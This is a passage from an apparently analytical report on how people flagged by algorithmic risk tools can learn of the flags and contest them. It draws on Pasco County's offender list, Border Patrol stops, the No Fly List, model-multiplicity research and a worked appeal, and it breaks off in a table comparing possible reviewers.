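- That there is a flag, and what it predicts or alleges.
- Who holds it, and which other agencies have received it.
- What officials have used it for so far, and what they may do next.
- The data behind it, with dates and sources, so that the person can spot an arrest that was somebody else's.
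- The deadline for a challenge, counted from the day the person receives the notice.
- Where and how to challenge it.

Testing the score itself takes more evidence than this, which the agency can supply once an appeal has begun.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked people what they would need to contest a public decision. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mainly in the Netherlands and Spain, choosing seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. In interviews of about an hour, each person imagined that their city had flagged them for illegal holiday letting, using a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use.

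The researchers first showed participants a letter from the city. It gave a first warning, listed a possible fine of up to €21,750, allowed six weeks to object by telephone, and included a case number for looking up how the city had used AI. Participants then received a sheet describing the system and the factors that had raised their score.

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The sheet gave weights, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, but these did not satisfy them. "Don't give me these numbers," said one, who wanted to know which rule they had broken. A weight does not show whether the city has missed a licence or wrongly believes a rental took place, and the person needs different evidence to answer each mistake. Some participants wanted to question the software itself only if they had never rented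 out their home, because that would be hard to prove.

People who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the software worked. Those with medium knowledge also wanted to know about the data, and those with experience of AI fairness wanted to know about the model and how it was developed. An agency can serve all of them by putting the reasons on the first page and the technical detail in an annex.

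Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen to them. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Those who considered challenging the system as a whole thought a group would have a better chance. One participant suggested that the city contact people to discuss the case before issuing any warning.

All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none faced a real fine. A few admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. A link to a public register is therefore a poor substitute for giving reasons in the letter. The study also concerned a flag about past conduct, so it is weaker evidence of what someone flagged for a future crime would need.

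### Pasco County's list

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 and set out to stop crimes before they happened. The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* describes the list of "prolific offenders" that his office began keeping in 2015. People got points for every arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Their scores rose further if they missed court dates, broke the terms of their probation or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim.

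Every three months a computer used the scores to produce a pool of candidates. The sheriff put the pool at about 1,800 people, according to a petition published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation. Analysts then chose 100 of them by hand. Even someone who knew their full criminal record could not have worked out whether they were on the list, because selection also depended on other people's records and on the analysts' judgement.

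Over five years, the list and related target lists included almost 1,000 people, at least a tenth of them under 18. Deputies checked on them more than 12,500 times, sometimes late at night. They also questioned relatives, fined households for long grass or missing house numbers, and fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens.

Deputies went to Rio Wojtecki's home at least 21 times in about five months. He was 15, and his only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles. The sheriff's office told the newspaper that he had a "criminal network" and belonged to a gang. He and his mother denied that he was in a gang, but the office would not elaborate, so they had no specific claim to answer. Another mother, Sheila Smith, told deputies on their fifth visit that her son was under house arrest in a different county, but they came looking for him at least three more times.

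The sheriff's office defended the programme by pointing to a fall in property crime. The newspaper found that property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and that violent crime rose only in Pasco. Two parents of listed teenagers had no complaints and were glad of the deputies' help, which supports offering visits to families but doesn't justify imposing them.

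Four residents sued in March 2021. One, Dalanea Taylor, had been on the list, and the other three were parents of people on it. Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021), filed for them by the law firm, includes a claim that the sheriff denied them due process. They alleged that the sheriff gave no notice or hearing before or after listing someone, and had no procedure for removing a name. To show a loss of liberty, not just reputation, they cited the home visits and a policy requiring deputies to arrest listed people for any suspected offence.

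The programme was only partly secret from the people on it. According to the complaint, deputies had instructions to tell them that the sheriff's office had singled them out and that they could either stop offending or face "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". The sheriff cited conversations about the consequences of being listed, while the plaintiffs said these were only informal warnings. In its *Order* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida left this dispute for trial and did not decide what notice, if any, the law required.

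The lack of a formal notice also led to a dispute about time limits, which a dated letter would have prevented. The sheriff argued that Robert Jones, one of the parents, had sued too late, because a deputy had warned him in September 2015 that crime would not be tolerated. Jones swore that he had not known of the programme until 2020. The judge held that the warning did not clearly inform Jones of the policy, and left open whether he had sued too late.

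The sheriff's office did send letters in 2021, as part of a research project. They went to adults the office considered prolific violent or drug offenders, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office sends letters to residents with criminal histories*. The Pasco Sheriff's Office (2021) was "pleased to inform" recipients that it had selected them for a programme of help and "increased accountability". The table compares this letter with the one the Delft researchers wrote for their interviews.

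| Contents of notice | Pasco letter | Delft specimen letter |
|---|---|---|
| That there is a flag | Yes, a "Prolific Offender" designation | States a finding of illegal letting and mentions an AI system |
| Who holds it | The sheriff's office, which shares the name with prosecutors and federal agencies | The city's housing department |
| What it is used for | Offers of help, and closer attention from police and prosecutors | A first warning, with a possible fine later |
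| The data behind it | No, only a mention of "recent criminal behavior" | Not in the letter, but online under a case number |
| Deadline | None | Six weeks |
| Where to challenge | No, only a telephone number for questions about the criteria | A telephone number for objections |

The Pasco letter was misleading about the data. A later assessment of the project, also published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, lists contact with deputies, which is not criminal behaviour, among the factors in the risk score. In the letter, the office did promise to remove the designation after two years without criminal activity, but this recourse does nothing for someone who should never have been on the list.

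The case ended in December 2024, shortly before trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the plaintiffs received $105,000 in total and paid their own legal fees. The sheriff stated that he had ended the programme and would not return to a substantially similar one, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the Institute for Justice's announcement, presents the settlement as an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. The agreement records that the checks interfered with the plaintiffs' "liberty interests", but also that the sheriff denies liability. His office called settling "strictly a financial decision" in a statement printed by Florida Phoenix (2024).

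The settlement ended the old programme but did not require the sheriff to write to the other people his office had listed. A lawyer in another county also cannot cite it as a ruling that police must tell people they are on a list. By the time of the settlement, the office had a new list of "focused offenders", which it started in January 2023 without any objective scoring.

### Border Patrol's traffic stops

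People on Pasco's list at least knew that deputies kept coming back, but a driver whom the police stop once may not suspect that software was involved. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) summarises a 2025 Associated Press investigation into the US Border Patrol. The agency uses software to search records from automated number-plate readers, flags vehicles as suspicious because of their driving patterns, and has officers stop them. Drivers in several states have reported such stops. In September 2025 an officer told a woman on a long road trip that her driving pattern had been flagged.

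People are rarely told that they have been flagged. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, reported that Border Patrol has "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" that analyse financial data and pass names to local police. One team picked out Kyle Olson as he drove across Montana. Local officers stopped him, supposedly for an obstructed number plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) quotes the agent's explanation, which refers to "financial activity patterns" associated with the drug trade. Olson learned of this explanation only because prosecutors had to give his defence the document containing it.

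In this practice, which lawyers call parallel construction, officers act on one source of information and then give a different, independent reason for what they did. A driver therefore usually learns of the flag only if the stop leads to a prosecution. If officers search the car, find nothing and let the driver go, there is no court case and no disclosure, so the drivers whose flags were most likely wrong are the least likely to hear about them.

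Border Patrol defended its work in statements to Cox's publication, 404 Media. The agency has not explained where the financial data come from, according to EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*. A driver who suspected a mistake in a bank record would not know which company to ask for a correction.

### The No Fly List

Passengers on the American government's secret No Fly List usually found out when an airline refused to let them board. They could complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), but until lawsuits forced a change, the department would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. Travellers therefore had to guess what the government suspected and try to disprove it.

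Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents challenged this procedure in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the procedure violated due process. She ordered the government to tell them whether they were on the list, and to give reasons specific enough for them to answer with evidence. If the reasons were classified, she suggested an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with security clearance. That October, more than four years after the case began, the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

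The government revised the procedure in 2015 for citizens and permanent residents whom an airline had refused to board because of the list:

1. The traveller applies to DHS TRIP, which tells them whether they are on the list.
2. If they are, they can ask for the criterion that the government applied and an unclassified summary of the reasons. The government may shorten the summary, or leave it out, to protect national security or law enforcement.
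3. The traveller can reply in writing and send evidence.
4. The head of the Transportation Security Administration decides whether to keep them on the list and gives a written decision.
5. The traveller can ask a federal appeals court to review that decision.

Four of the original plaintiffs, who were still on the list, argued that this was not enough and asked for all the reasons, the underlying evidence and a live hearing where they could question witnesses. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected their claim. It accepted that the list seriously restricted their freedom to travel, but held that the government had taken reasonable steps to treat them fairly, given the risk of disclosing secrets. Together the two rulings give citizens a right to know that they have been flagged and usually something about why, but not to see the government's whole case.

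The government can also take someone off the list during a lawsuit, as it did with Yonas Fikre. The Supreme Court still let his case continue in 2024, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the same rule when the Pasco sheriff argued that ending his programme had made an injunction pointless.

The Department of Homeland Security has said that about 98 per cent of DHS TRIP applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist, the larger database from which the No Fly List is drawn. Many have a name similar to a listed person's, and others were delayed for unrelated reasons. The department can give applicants a redress number to use when they book flights, so that airlines stop confusing them with somebody else.

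The 98 per cent figure is the share of applicants with no connection to the watchlist, not the watchlist's error rate. If 10,000 people apply, about 200 have some connection to the watchlist, and the figure does not show how many of those 200 should be on it. It also excludes listed people who never apply. It does show that the department can resolve most complaints without revealing any intelligence about the applicant, because there is none.

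### The police case for secrecy

Police have three good reasons to keep some flags secret. A suspect who learns of a live investigation may destroy evidence, warn accomplices or run. Details in a notice may identify an informant, for example if the notice mentions a meeting that only one person knew about. And offenders who know what the software looks for can avoid detection by changing their route or splitting a payment into smaller ones.

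The reasons for secrecy justify withholding different things. A live investigation can justify hiding the flag itself, but only until officers act openly or close the case. The need to protect an informant may last for decades, but it justifies withholding only the details that could identify them. The risk that people will evade detection is a reason to hide the thresholds and patterns the system uses, but not a recorded arrest, which the person cannot change.

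None of these reasons would have justified Pasco's practice. The sheriff wanted listed people to know that deputies were watching them, since the visits were supposed to deter crime, but the office did not give them the data behind the listing or a way to dispute it. The Pasco Sheriff's Office (2020) told the Tampa Bay Times that it never intended to "publicly disparage any person". That is a sensible reason not to publish names, but not to keep the data from the people named. Southern Legal Counsel's *Civil Rights Organizations File Appeal* (2024) describes a long dispute with the office over a request for demographic data with the names removed, which would not have disparaged anyone.

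Border Patrol's argument for secrecy is stronger before a stop, because warning the driver would defeat the purpose. Once officers have searched a car and found nothing, they may still want to hide the pattern they were looking for, but the driver already knows that the police were interested.

Agencies also sometimes use secrecy to avoid a challenge. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training slide on facial recognition that advised officers: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." Exculpatory evidence helps the defence, which is a reason to disclose the software's role. Someone outside the investigating unit should therefore approve any decision to withhold notice, and the unit should have to say which of the three risks applies.

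### Between full notice and silence

An agency with a real need for secrecy can still choose among several partial measures.

| Option | What the person gets | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed notice | A full notice, but later | Everything until then |
| Summary of the reasons | The flag and the main allegation | Sources, methods and some evidence |
| Access through a regulator | An independent check of the file | Usually the result, and whether there was a flag |
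| Security-cleared advocate | Somebody who sees the secret evidence and argues against it | The evidence itself |
| Periodic review without a request | A chance of removal without having to ask | Everything, possibly including the review |

Delayed notice suits live investigations. American federal wiretap law is a useful model, since it requires that the people named in a wiretap order be notified within 90 days after it ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. The same rule would work for a traffic stop. Officials may keep renewing the delay, so notice should go out automatically on a fixed date unless a judge agrees to postpone it further. The flagged person also loses time, and by then a witness may have forgotten where that person was.

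A summary lets the person answer while the flag is still in force, but its usefulness depends on how specific it is. Rio Wojtecki could have answered "seen with two named gang members on 4 May" by showing that he was at school, but "links to a criminal network" would have given him nothing specific to rebut. In *Secretary of State v AF* (2009), a case about terrorism suspects living under strict controls, Britain's highest court ruled that the suspects had to know at least enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions, even if the government kept the rest secret.

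When police refuse to disclose data about a person, Article 17 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive lets the data protection authority examine the file on the person's behalf. The authority may then tell them only that it has made the necessary checks and that they can go to court. It can find an unlawful entry or an obvious mix-up, but it cannot ask the person about facts missing from the file. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the person must be able to challenge the authority's conclusion in court.

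A security-cleared advocate, called a special advocate in British cases, can do more by questioning the secret evidence and arguing that officials should disclose more of it. Once advocates have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person without permission. An advocate may read that the person attended a meeting in Leeds but be unable to ask whether they were there that day. An advocate therefore works best when the person also receives a summary, so that they can supply an alibi before the advocate reads the secret evidence. Using an advocate is also the most expensive option, and hard to justify for a flag that leads only to a single traffic stop.

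Periodic review helps people who don't know they are flagged or are afraid to complain. The reviewer should remove the flag unless somebody can give a current reason to keep it. But a review that uses only the agency's own records will repeat any mistake in them. The Pasco sheriff's office produced a new pool of candidates every three months, and deputies still went to the wrong county for Sheila Smith's son.

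These measures work better in combination. When police already visit the people on a list, they rarely have reason to withhold any of the six items, except details that would identify an informant. A driver stopped because of a secret pattern should be told later that a flag prompted the stop, and a regulator should check the parts the police cannot disclose. Someone barred from flying needs immediate notice of their status, a summary specific enough to answer, and an advocate to address the evidence that remains secret. If even the existence of a flag has to stay hidden, the agency should at least have someone outside the unit review it regularly.

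## Choosing the evidence and grounds that can overturn a flag

A probation service might tell a man that his risk score is 0.73, mainly because of his age and two arrests for violence. This explains the score but doesn't let him check whether it is right. For that, he would need to confirm that both arrests were his, find out what the score would be without one of them, and see how the service scored similar people. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, calls these steps verification, testing and comparison, and argues that most rules on automated decisions give people an explanation but no means of taking any of these steps.

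### Where challenges fail

Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail. The examples here apply them to risk flags.

| Point of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No reasons | Officers stop a driver and do not mention the flag |
| Reasons without evidence | A sheriff's office says a boy has a "criminal network" but not who is in it |
| Evidence without a forum | A man can prove that an arrest was somebody else's, but the police have no procedure for removing names |
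| A forum without standards | A panel hears the appeal, but no rule says what would persuade it |
| Standards without a remedy | The agency accepts that the arrest is wrong and leaves the flag in place |

To find out how much access to evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 court cases, regulatory actions and formal complaints from 2012 to 2025 about decisions in which an algorithm played a material part. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000. In the 120 cases that had ended, claimants with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 out of 109, and those without it in 1 out of 11. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference, and all four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

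Stewart does not claim that access caused the success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. The coding also makes the effect of access harder to isolate. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a strong case could count as access. Stewart coded Eric Loomis as having no access, although he saw his COMPAS scores and could check the answers behind them. One person did all the coding, but a second pass through 50 cases two weeks later produced the same result on access in 47.

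The counts also vary within the paper. Its list of cases shows 13 failures without access, not ten, but the text describes three of those 13 as failures with access. The gap is large whichever count is used, but few of the cases resemble an ordinary appeal against one flag. For instance, the survey counts the end of Chicago's heat list as a success, but this doesn't show whether anyone could have had their own name removed. The survey supports asking for evidence early, but a flagged person can't use it to estimate their chance of winning.

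Eight claimants had access and still lost. Six of them were suing online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what their users post.

### Running the score again

As a remedy, Stewart proposes a right to rerun the system with changed inputs. After an adverse decision, the person would have 30 days to ask for a test version of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their record and see the score for each, but not the model's internal workings. If a change that ought to be irrelevant moved the score across the threshold, or shifted the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points, they would have grounds for an appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference. If the organisation had not kept the right version of the model, the presumption would favour the person.

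The obvious objection is that people could game the system. Uber argued in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that drivers could manipulate its fraud detection if the company explained the main factors, as Metikoš describes in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*. Stewart replies that 50 queries are enough to find out whether a system reacts to a particular fact, but far too few to reconstruct a complicated model.

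That reply doesn't work for the simple scores that many justice agencies use. If a scorecard adds up points for 13 yes-or-no questions, 14 queries reveal every weight, one for the original record and one with each answer changed in turn. For these tools, the better defence is that nobody can undo a recorded arrest, though a defendant can change their answers to a questionnaire. Metikoš suggests that developers avoid inputs that people can easily manipulate.

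For fraud detection and criminal investigation, Stewart would have a licensed representative or an inspector test the system on people's behalf, rather than let them query it directly. Someone on a police list would therefore probably need an intermediary, although a person could test their own sentencing score.

Organisations can cheat, for example by making the test version behave better than the live one, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks. Even a rerun done honestly repeats any fault in the program. OxRec's swapped formulas would have produced the same wrong category every time, so somebody also has to compare the result with the published formula.

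On cost, Stewart points to American credit reports, which about 4 per cent of consumers dispute each year, at $5 to $10 per dispute. Disputes about risk flags would probably cost more, because somebody may have to find a custody record or call a police station. Stewart's figures are also estimates for a system that nobody has built yet.

### Two ways for a flag to be wrong

A rerun shows how the score responds to a change, but not which responses should overturn the flag. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that question by holding authorities to their own rules. As before, *y* is 1 if the person did or will do what the flag says, and *τ* is the threshold, but *p(x)* now means the true probability that *y* is 1, given the true facts *x*. The authority doesn't know the true probability and may have some facts wrong. It therefore works with a model's estimate, *p̂*, and with the recorded facts,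 *x̃*. This gives three decisions to compare:

- The actual decision, *d̂*, is to flag the person if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*.
- The epistemically correct decision, *d*, is to flag the person if *p(x)* > *τ*.
- The normatively correct decision, *d\**, is to flag the person if *y* = 1.

A flag is normatively contestable if it is wrong about the person (*d̂* ≠ *d\**). It is epistemically contestable if the true facts did not justify it under the authority's own threshold (*d̂* ≠ *d*).

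A flag can be wrong in the epistemic sense but not the normative sense, or the reverse. Suppose the threshold for a flag is a 50 per cent risk of offending. If a man's true risk is 60 per cent and he never offends, his flag was epistemically right but normatively wrong. If a faulty model gives 55 per cent to a man whose true risk is 20 per cent, his flag is epistemically wrong even if he later offends.

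An appellant who relies on either definition accepts the authority's aims and its threshold. This is useful in a negotiation, because the appellant can argue that the authority has failed to follow its own policy, but the appellant cannot use either definition to object to the policy itself.

### Why standard explanations are not enough

Several methods can explain a model's output without access to its internal workings. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the person's record that would have reversed the result. LIME makes many small changes to the record, fits a simple linear model to the results, and reports whether each fact raises or lowers the score. The anchors method looks for a few conditions that almost always lead to the same result when similar records meet them.

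Such explanations can expose absurdities. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records and found a rejected applicant whom the model would have accepted if he had asked to borrow 1,382 instead of 1,344. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The explanation proves only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near this applicant, not that his rejection was wrong.

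An example adapted from their proofs shows why. Let *x* measure the seriousness of a person's record from 0 to 1, and suppose the true risk equals *x* and the threshold is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the risk as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. A man with *x* = 0.7 gets an estimate of 0.6, so the model flags him. If his record were slightly worse, at *x* = 0.76, his estimate would be 0.48 and the model would not flag him. A counterfactual explanation would reveal this, and he would rightly call it ridiculous. But the model's mistake is failing to flag people at 0.76. His own flag is correct because his true risk is 70 per cent, which is above the threshold.

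LIME proves even less. For a man at 0.6, its explanation would be that a worse record lowers the risk, which is false. Yet the model correctly flags everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so its decisions near him are right even though its probabilities are wrong. For someone at 0.55, an Anchor might be that the model flags anybody between 0.25 and 0.75. The flag is justified for him but not for a neighbour at 0.49.

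Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more favourable to counterfactuals, largely because they apply a lower standard. They distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and define contestability by the first standard. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that meets the second. An appeal body can accept both arguments. An absurd counterfactual is a good reason to open a review and have an analyst examine the model, but not to remove the flag.

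Even as a trigger, a counterfactual helps only if it is the right one. Many changes to a record would reverse the result, and the authority chooses which to disclose, so it may pick one that reveals nothing awkward. Huang and Grote therefore also want people to be able to put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker, since most people do not know which of their circumstances matter. They accept that case workers cost money and that too many queries could expose other people's data. Their argument, like that of Freiesleben and colleagues, is mainly about fully automated decisions. When an officer makes the final decision, the appellant also has to find out how the officer used the score.

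### Evidence that does justify reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an authority to reverse its decision. The simplest is proof that an input was wrong. If the person proves that the true facts are *x* and not *x̃*, and the model gives a different result for *x*, the authority should remove the flag. This argument assumes that the model is sound, which an authority that relies on the model can hardly deny. If the score stays above the threshold with the correct input, the authority should still correct the record, but the error alone is not grounds for removing the flag.

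Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong inputs. Huang and Grote imagine a woman refused a mortgage because the bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would discover the error only if the bank happened to send her a counterfactual about that ratio. The bank could far more easily show her the record and ask whether it is right.

The second kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models. It arises because developers make many choices that the data do not settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random number that starts the training. If 70 out of 100 equally accurate models flag a man and 30 do not, either the 70 are wrong about him or the 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. In general, the chance of an epistemic error is at least

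min(share of models that flag the person, share that do not)

This minimum can never exceed 50 per cent, and it does not show which side is wrong. It also depends on the recorded facts being correct. Freiesleben and colleagues add that analysts must draw the models at random, without looking at the person's record. Otherwise either side could keep training models until one gave the result it wanted.

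An agency can do this without much new technology. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues propose retraining the model several times and measuring how much the versions disagree about each person (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026). They argue that the AI Act's accuracy rules, which refer to performance for specific persons, support giving this information to the agencies that use high-risk systems. The agencies could then see which results are too unstable to rely on.

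The best evidence on how often this ground would help comes from Catalonia, whose prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of 10,135 releases to build 78 similarly accurate scoring models. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, counting a person as a reoffender if they returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. All 78 models classified nearly 70 per cent of these people the same way, and two models picked at random gave a person the same classification 91 per cent of the time. Although the models weighted the same facts quite differently, their classifications differed mostly for people close to the threshold.

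A second model would probably classify most flagged people the same way, but the classification could still be wrong. The models agreed partly because they made the same mistakes, and each was wrong about a large share of people. An agency should not treat unanimity among its models as proof that an appeal has no merit. Singh and Castillo required every model to have similar error rates across groups and never to lower a person's estimated risk because of an adverse fact, which may have increased agreement. Earlier studies of other data, including COMPAS, often found more disagreement.

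They suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, so one low enough score prevents a flag. They call this a "built-in appeal" because people benefit without having to know that the models' scores differ. Compared with the researchers' basic scoring model, this method cut the false positive rate from 43 to 28 per cent but raised the false negative rate from 17 to 31 per cent. In the 2019 group, that would mean about 200 fewer wrong flags and about 75 more missed reoffenders. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the flag leads to. The training data left out people released between 2015 and 2018 who had not reoffended, which probably made the models' scores too high, so a higher threshold might have brought much of the same improvement.

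Disagreement between models may also matter less when an officer makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research rarely tested whether differences between models changed people's decisions.

The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model did not use. Huang and Grote give the example of a vegan whom a model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, because vegans often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. On a police list, the equivalent might be the Chicago man who was already serving two consecutive four-year sentences. The software's estimate could have been accurate for people with his record in general but wrong about his chances of being involved in a shooting on the street.

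Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are correct, taking more facts into account cannot, on average, increase the number of wrong decisions when the threshold is 50 per cent. At other thresholds, the result holds if the two kinds of error are weighted as the threshold implies. At a threshold of 30 per cent, for example, a missed offender counts as 2.3 times as bad as a wrong flag. The result is difficult to apply in practice because the model has no weight for the new fact, so a human has to judge how much difference it makes.

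### When the flag is about the future

Someone flagged for a future offence has to show that the estimated probability of their offending is wrong or out of date. They cannot prove the prediction itself false, because the outcome is not yet known.

When the tool ignores a relevant fact, the reviewer can sometimes use records to estimate how much that fact matters. Suppose the threshold for a flag is a 25 per cent chance of reoffending, and a man has completed a treatment programme that the tool does not ask about. If the service has records of 200 people with his score who completed the programme, and 30 of them reoffended, the rate is 15 per cent. This still judges him by his resemblance to others, but the comparison group is closer to his circumstances. The reviewer should check whether the 200 were already less likely to reoffend when they joined, but even if they were, the figure may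 describe him better than the original score does.

Time since release is another ignored fact. Singh and Castillo note that most people who reoffend do so within a year of release. Suppose a man has a 25 per cent risk over two years, made up of 15 percentage points in the first year and 10 in the second. If he gets through the first year without offending, his risk for the second is 10 out of the remaining 85, or about 12 per cent. The original estimate no longer describes him, even if it was right when it was made. A service that keeps the flag in place for the full two years spends the second year acting on an estimate about twice his remaining risk.

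### A worked appeal

In a hypothetical example, a probation service adds up each person's points and flags anyone with 12 or more. It has published the scorecard and the threshold, and its tests show that people with exactly 12 points have a 25 per cent chance of being arrested for violence within two years. Owen Marsh, who is 23, has 17 points.

| Item | Points as recorded | Points after correction |
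|---|---|---|
| Under 25 (4 points) | 4 | 4 |
| Arrests for violence in the past five years (3 each) | 6 | 3 |
| Other arrests in the past five years (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| Any arrest in the past 12 months (2 points) | 2 | 0 |
| First arrest before the age of 18 (2 points) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 12 |

The service's letter lists each arrest with its date. Marsh does not recognise the latest, for assault eight months ago. He asks for the custody record, which shows another man with the same name but a different date of birth and fingerprints. A counterfactual explanation might have told him, correctly, that he would not have been flagged if he had no arrests for violence, but that would not have led him to the mistake.

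The reviewer removes the assault arrest and recalculates the whole score. It falls by three points because the arrest was for a violent offense, and by another two because it was the only arrest in the past 12 months. Subtracting only the first three would have given 14. The corrected score is 12, which is still just enough for a flag. If the threshold had been 13, the flag would have been removed and the appeal would have ended there.

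Marsh then asks about other models, and learns that the developers had tested a second scorecard that was just as accurate overall and does not flag him. This is weak evidence by itself, because two models are too few to estimate how often models disagree about him, and he might have asked for this one because he knew it would help. The service therefore asks an analyst who has not seen his file to retrain the model on different samples of the original data. The analyst discards any version that is less accurate and continues until there are 50 to compare. Of these, 29 flag Marsh and 21 do not.

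On these figures, a model picked at random has at least a 42 per cent chance of being wrong about him, plus or minus about 14 points because there are only 50 models. When the analyst runs his uncorrected record, which includes the false arrest, 48 of the 50 models flag it. The false arrest had hidden the disagreement between models, so a reviewer should correct the data before comparing them.

If the service follows Singh and Castillo and accepts the lowest result, it will remove Marsh's flag, but if it requires most of the models to clear a person, it will keep the flag. Either rule is defensible, but the service needs to choose one before it sees the case. Otherwise Marsh can present his evidence, but there is no standard for judging it, and the result depends on which reviewer he gets.

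If the service has no such rule, Marsh can still offer a fact that the scorecard ignores. His one real arrest for violence followed a fight with a housemate, and Marsh has since moved out. The reviewer cannot put this into the formula, but because Marsh's score is exactly on the threshold and the models are nearly evenly split, even a modest reduction in his risk is enough to justify removing the flag.

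### Grounds that do not require a wrong score

An appellant may also have a case without showing that their own score is wrong. One ground is that nobody has tested the tool on people like them. Jeffrey Ewert won on this ground in Canada. The appellant should ask for the study that the agency relies on, and check whom it covered, when, and what outcome it measured. A test on convicted prisoners is weak evidence of how well the tool works for people who have never been to prison. If there is no suitable study, the reviewer should set the score aside and decide on the other evidence until the agency has done one.

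An agency may object that small groups will always lack good studies, and that an officer's unaided judgement may be worse than an untested score. This objection has some force when the tool works well for similar groups and the agency is collecting the missing data. It is weak if the agency has known for years that the data was missing. Metikoš warns against using a right to an explanation to make people responsible for repairing a bad tool that judged them, and only the agency can provide a missing study.

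An appellant can also contest a flag on the ground that the tool used an unlawful variable. A counterfactual is the right test here, because the appellant only needs to change one fact and see whether the result changes. Huang and Grote argue that this need not be the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Suppose a man would not have been flagged if he had one fewer arrest, and would also not have been flagged if he were white. He can rely on the second counterfactual even though the agency gives him the first as its explanation. He also does not have to prove that the tool treats his whole group badly.

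The test takes more work when characteristics have to be changed in combination. Suppose a tool flags people with a certain record if they are either Black or female. It would still flag a Black woman with that record if she changed either fact alone, so she would have to change both to expose the problem. With five yes-or-no characteristics there are 31 combinations to try, which fits within Stewart's limit of 50 queries, but with six there are 63. Many tools leave out race and use proxies such as neighbourhood. Changing the person's race then has no effect on the score, so the appellant needs error rates by group instead. Which variables are unlawful depends on the country and the use. In Loomis's case, the court allowed the tool to consider his sex.

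The last ground is that the consequence is out of proportion to the risk. A threshold reflects a judgement about harm, whether or not anybody has written it down. Let *b* be the good done by flagging someone who would offend, and *h* the harm done by flagging someone who would not. A flag does more good than harm on average only if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which means that the risk *p* must be above

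*h* / (*h* + *b*)

Suppose Marsh's service set its threshold at 25 per cent when a flag led only to an offer of job training. That choice implies that a right flag does three times as much good as a wrong one does harm. If the police later use the same list to choose whom to visit at home, and this triples the harm of a wrong flag without preventing any more violence, the threshold should rise to 50 per cent. Marsh could then accept that his risk is 25 per cent and still have a strong case against the visits. The reviewer could stop them and leave the offer of training open.

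## Deciding who reviews the flag and how they must review it

Owen Marsh's appeal would have failed before a reviewer who could not get the custody record, have an analyst retrain the model or stop the police visits. An agency therefore has to choose a reviewer with these powers and set rules for using them. The rules matter as much as the choice of reviewer, because people often fail to notice when a computer's recommendation is wrong.

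### Four possible reviewers

The entries below are typical, though they vary between countries and agencies.

| Reviewer | Independence | Speed | Cost | Power to see the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit that issued the flag | Low | Days | Lowest | Sees the score and inputs, seldom the code |
| A separate unit in the same agency | Moderate | Weeks | Low | Full, if the contract with the supplier allows it |
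| An ombudsman or regulator | High | Months | Usually free to the appellant | Regulators can often demand it; ombudsmen vary |
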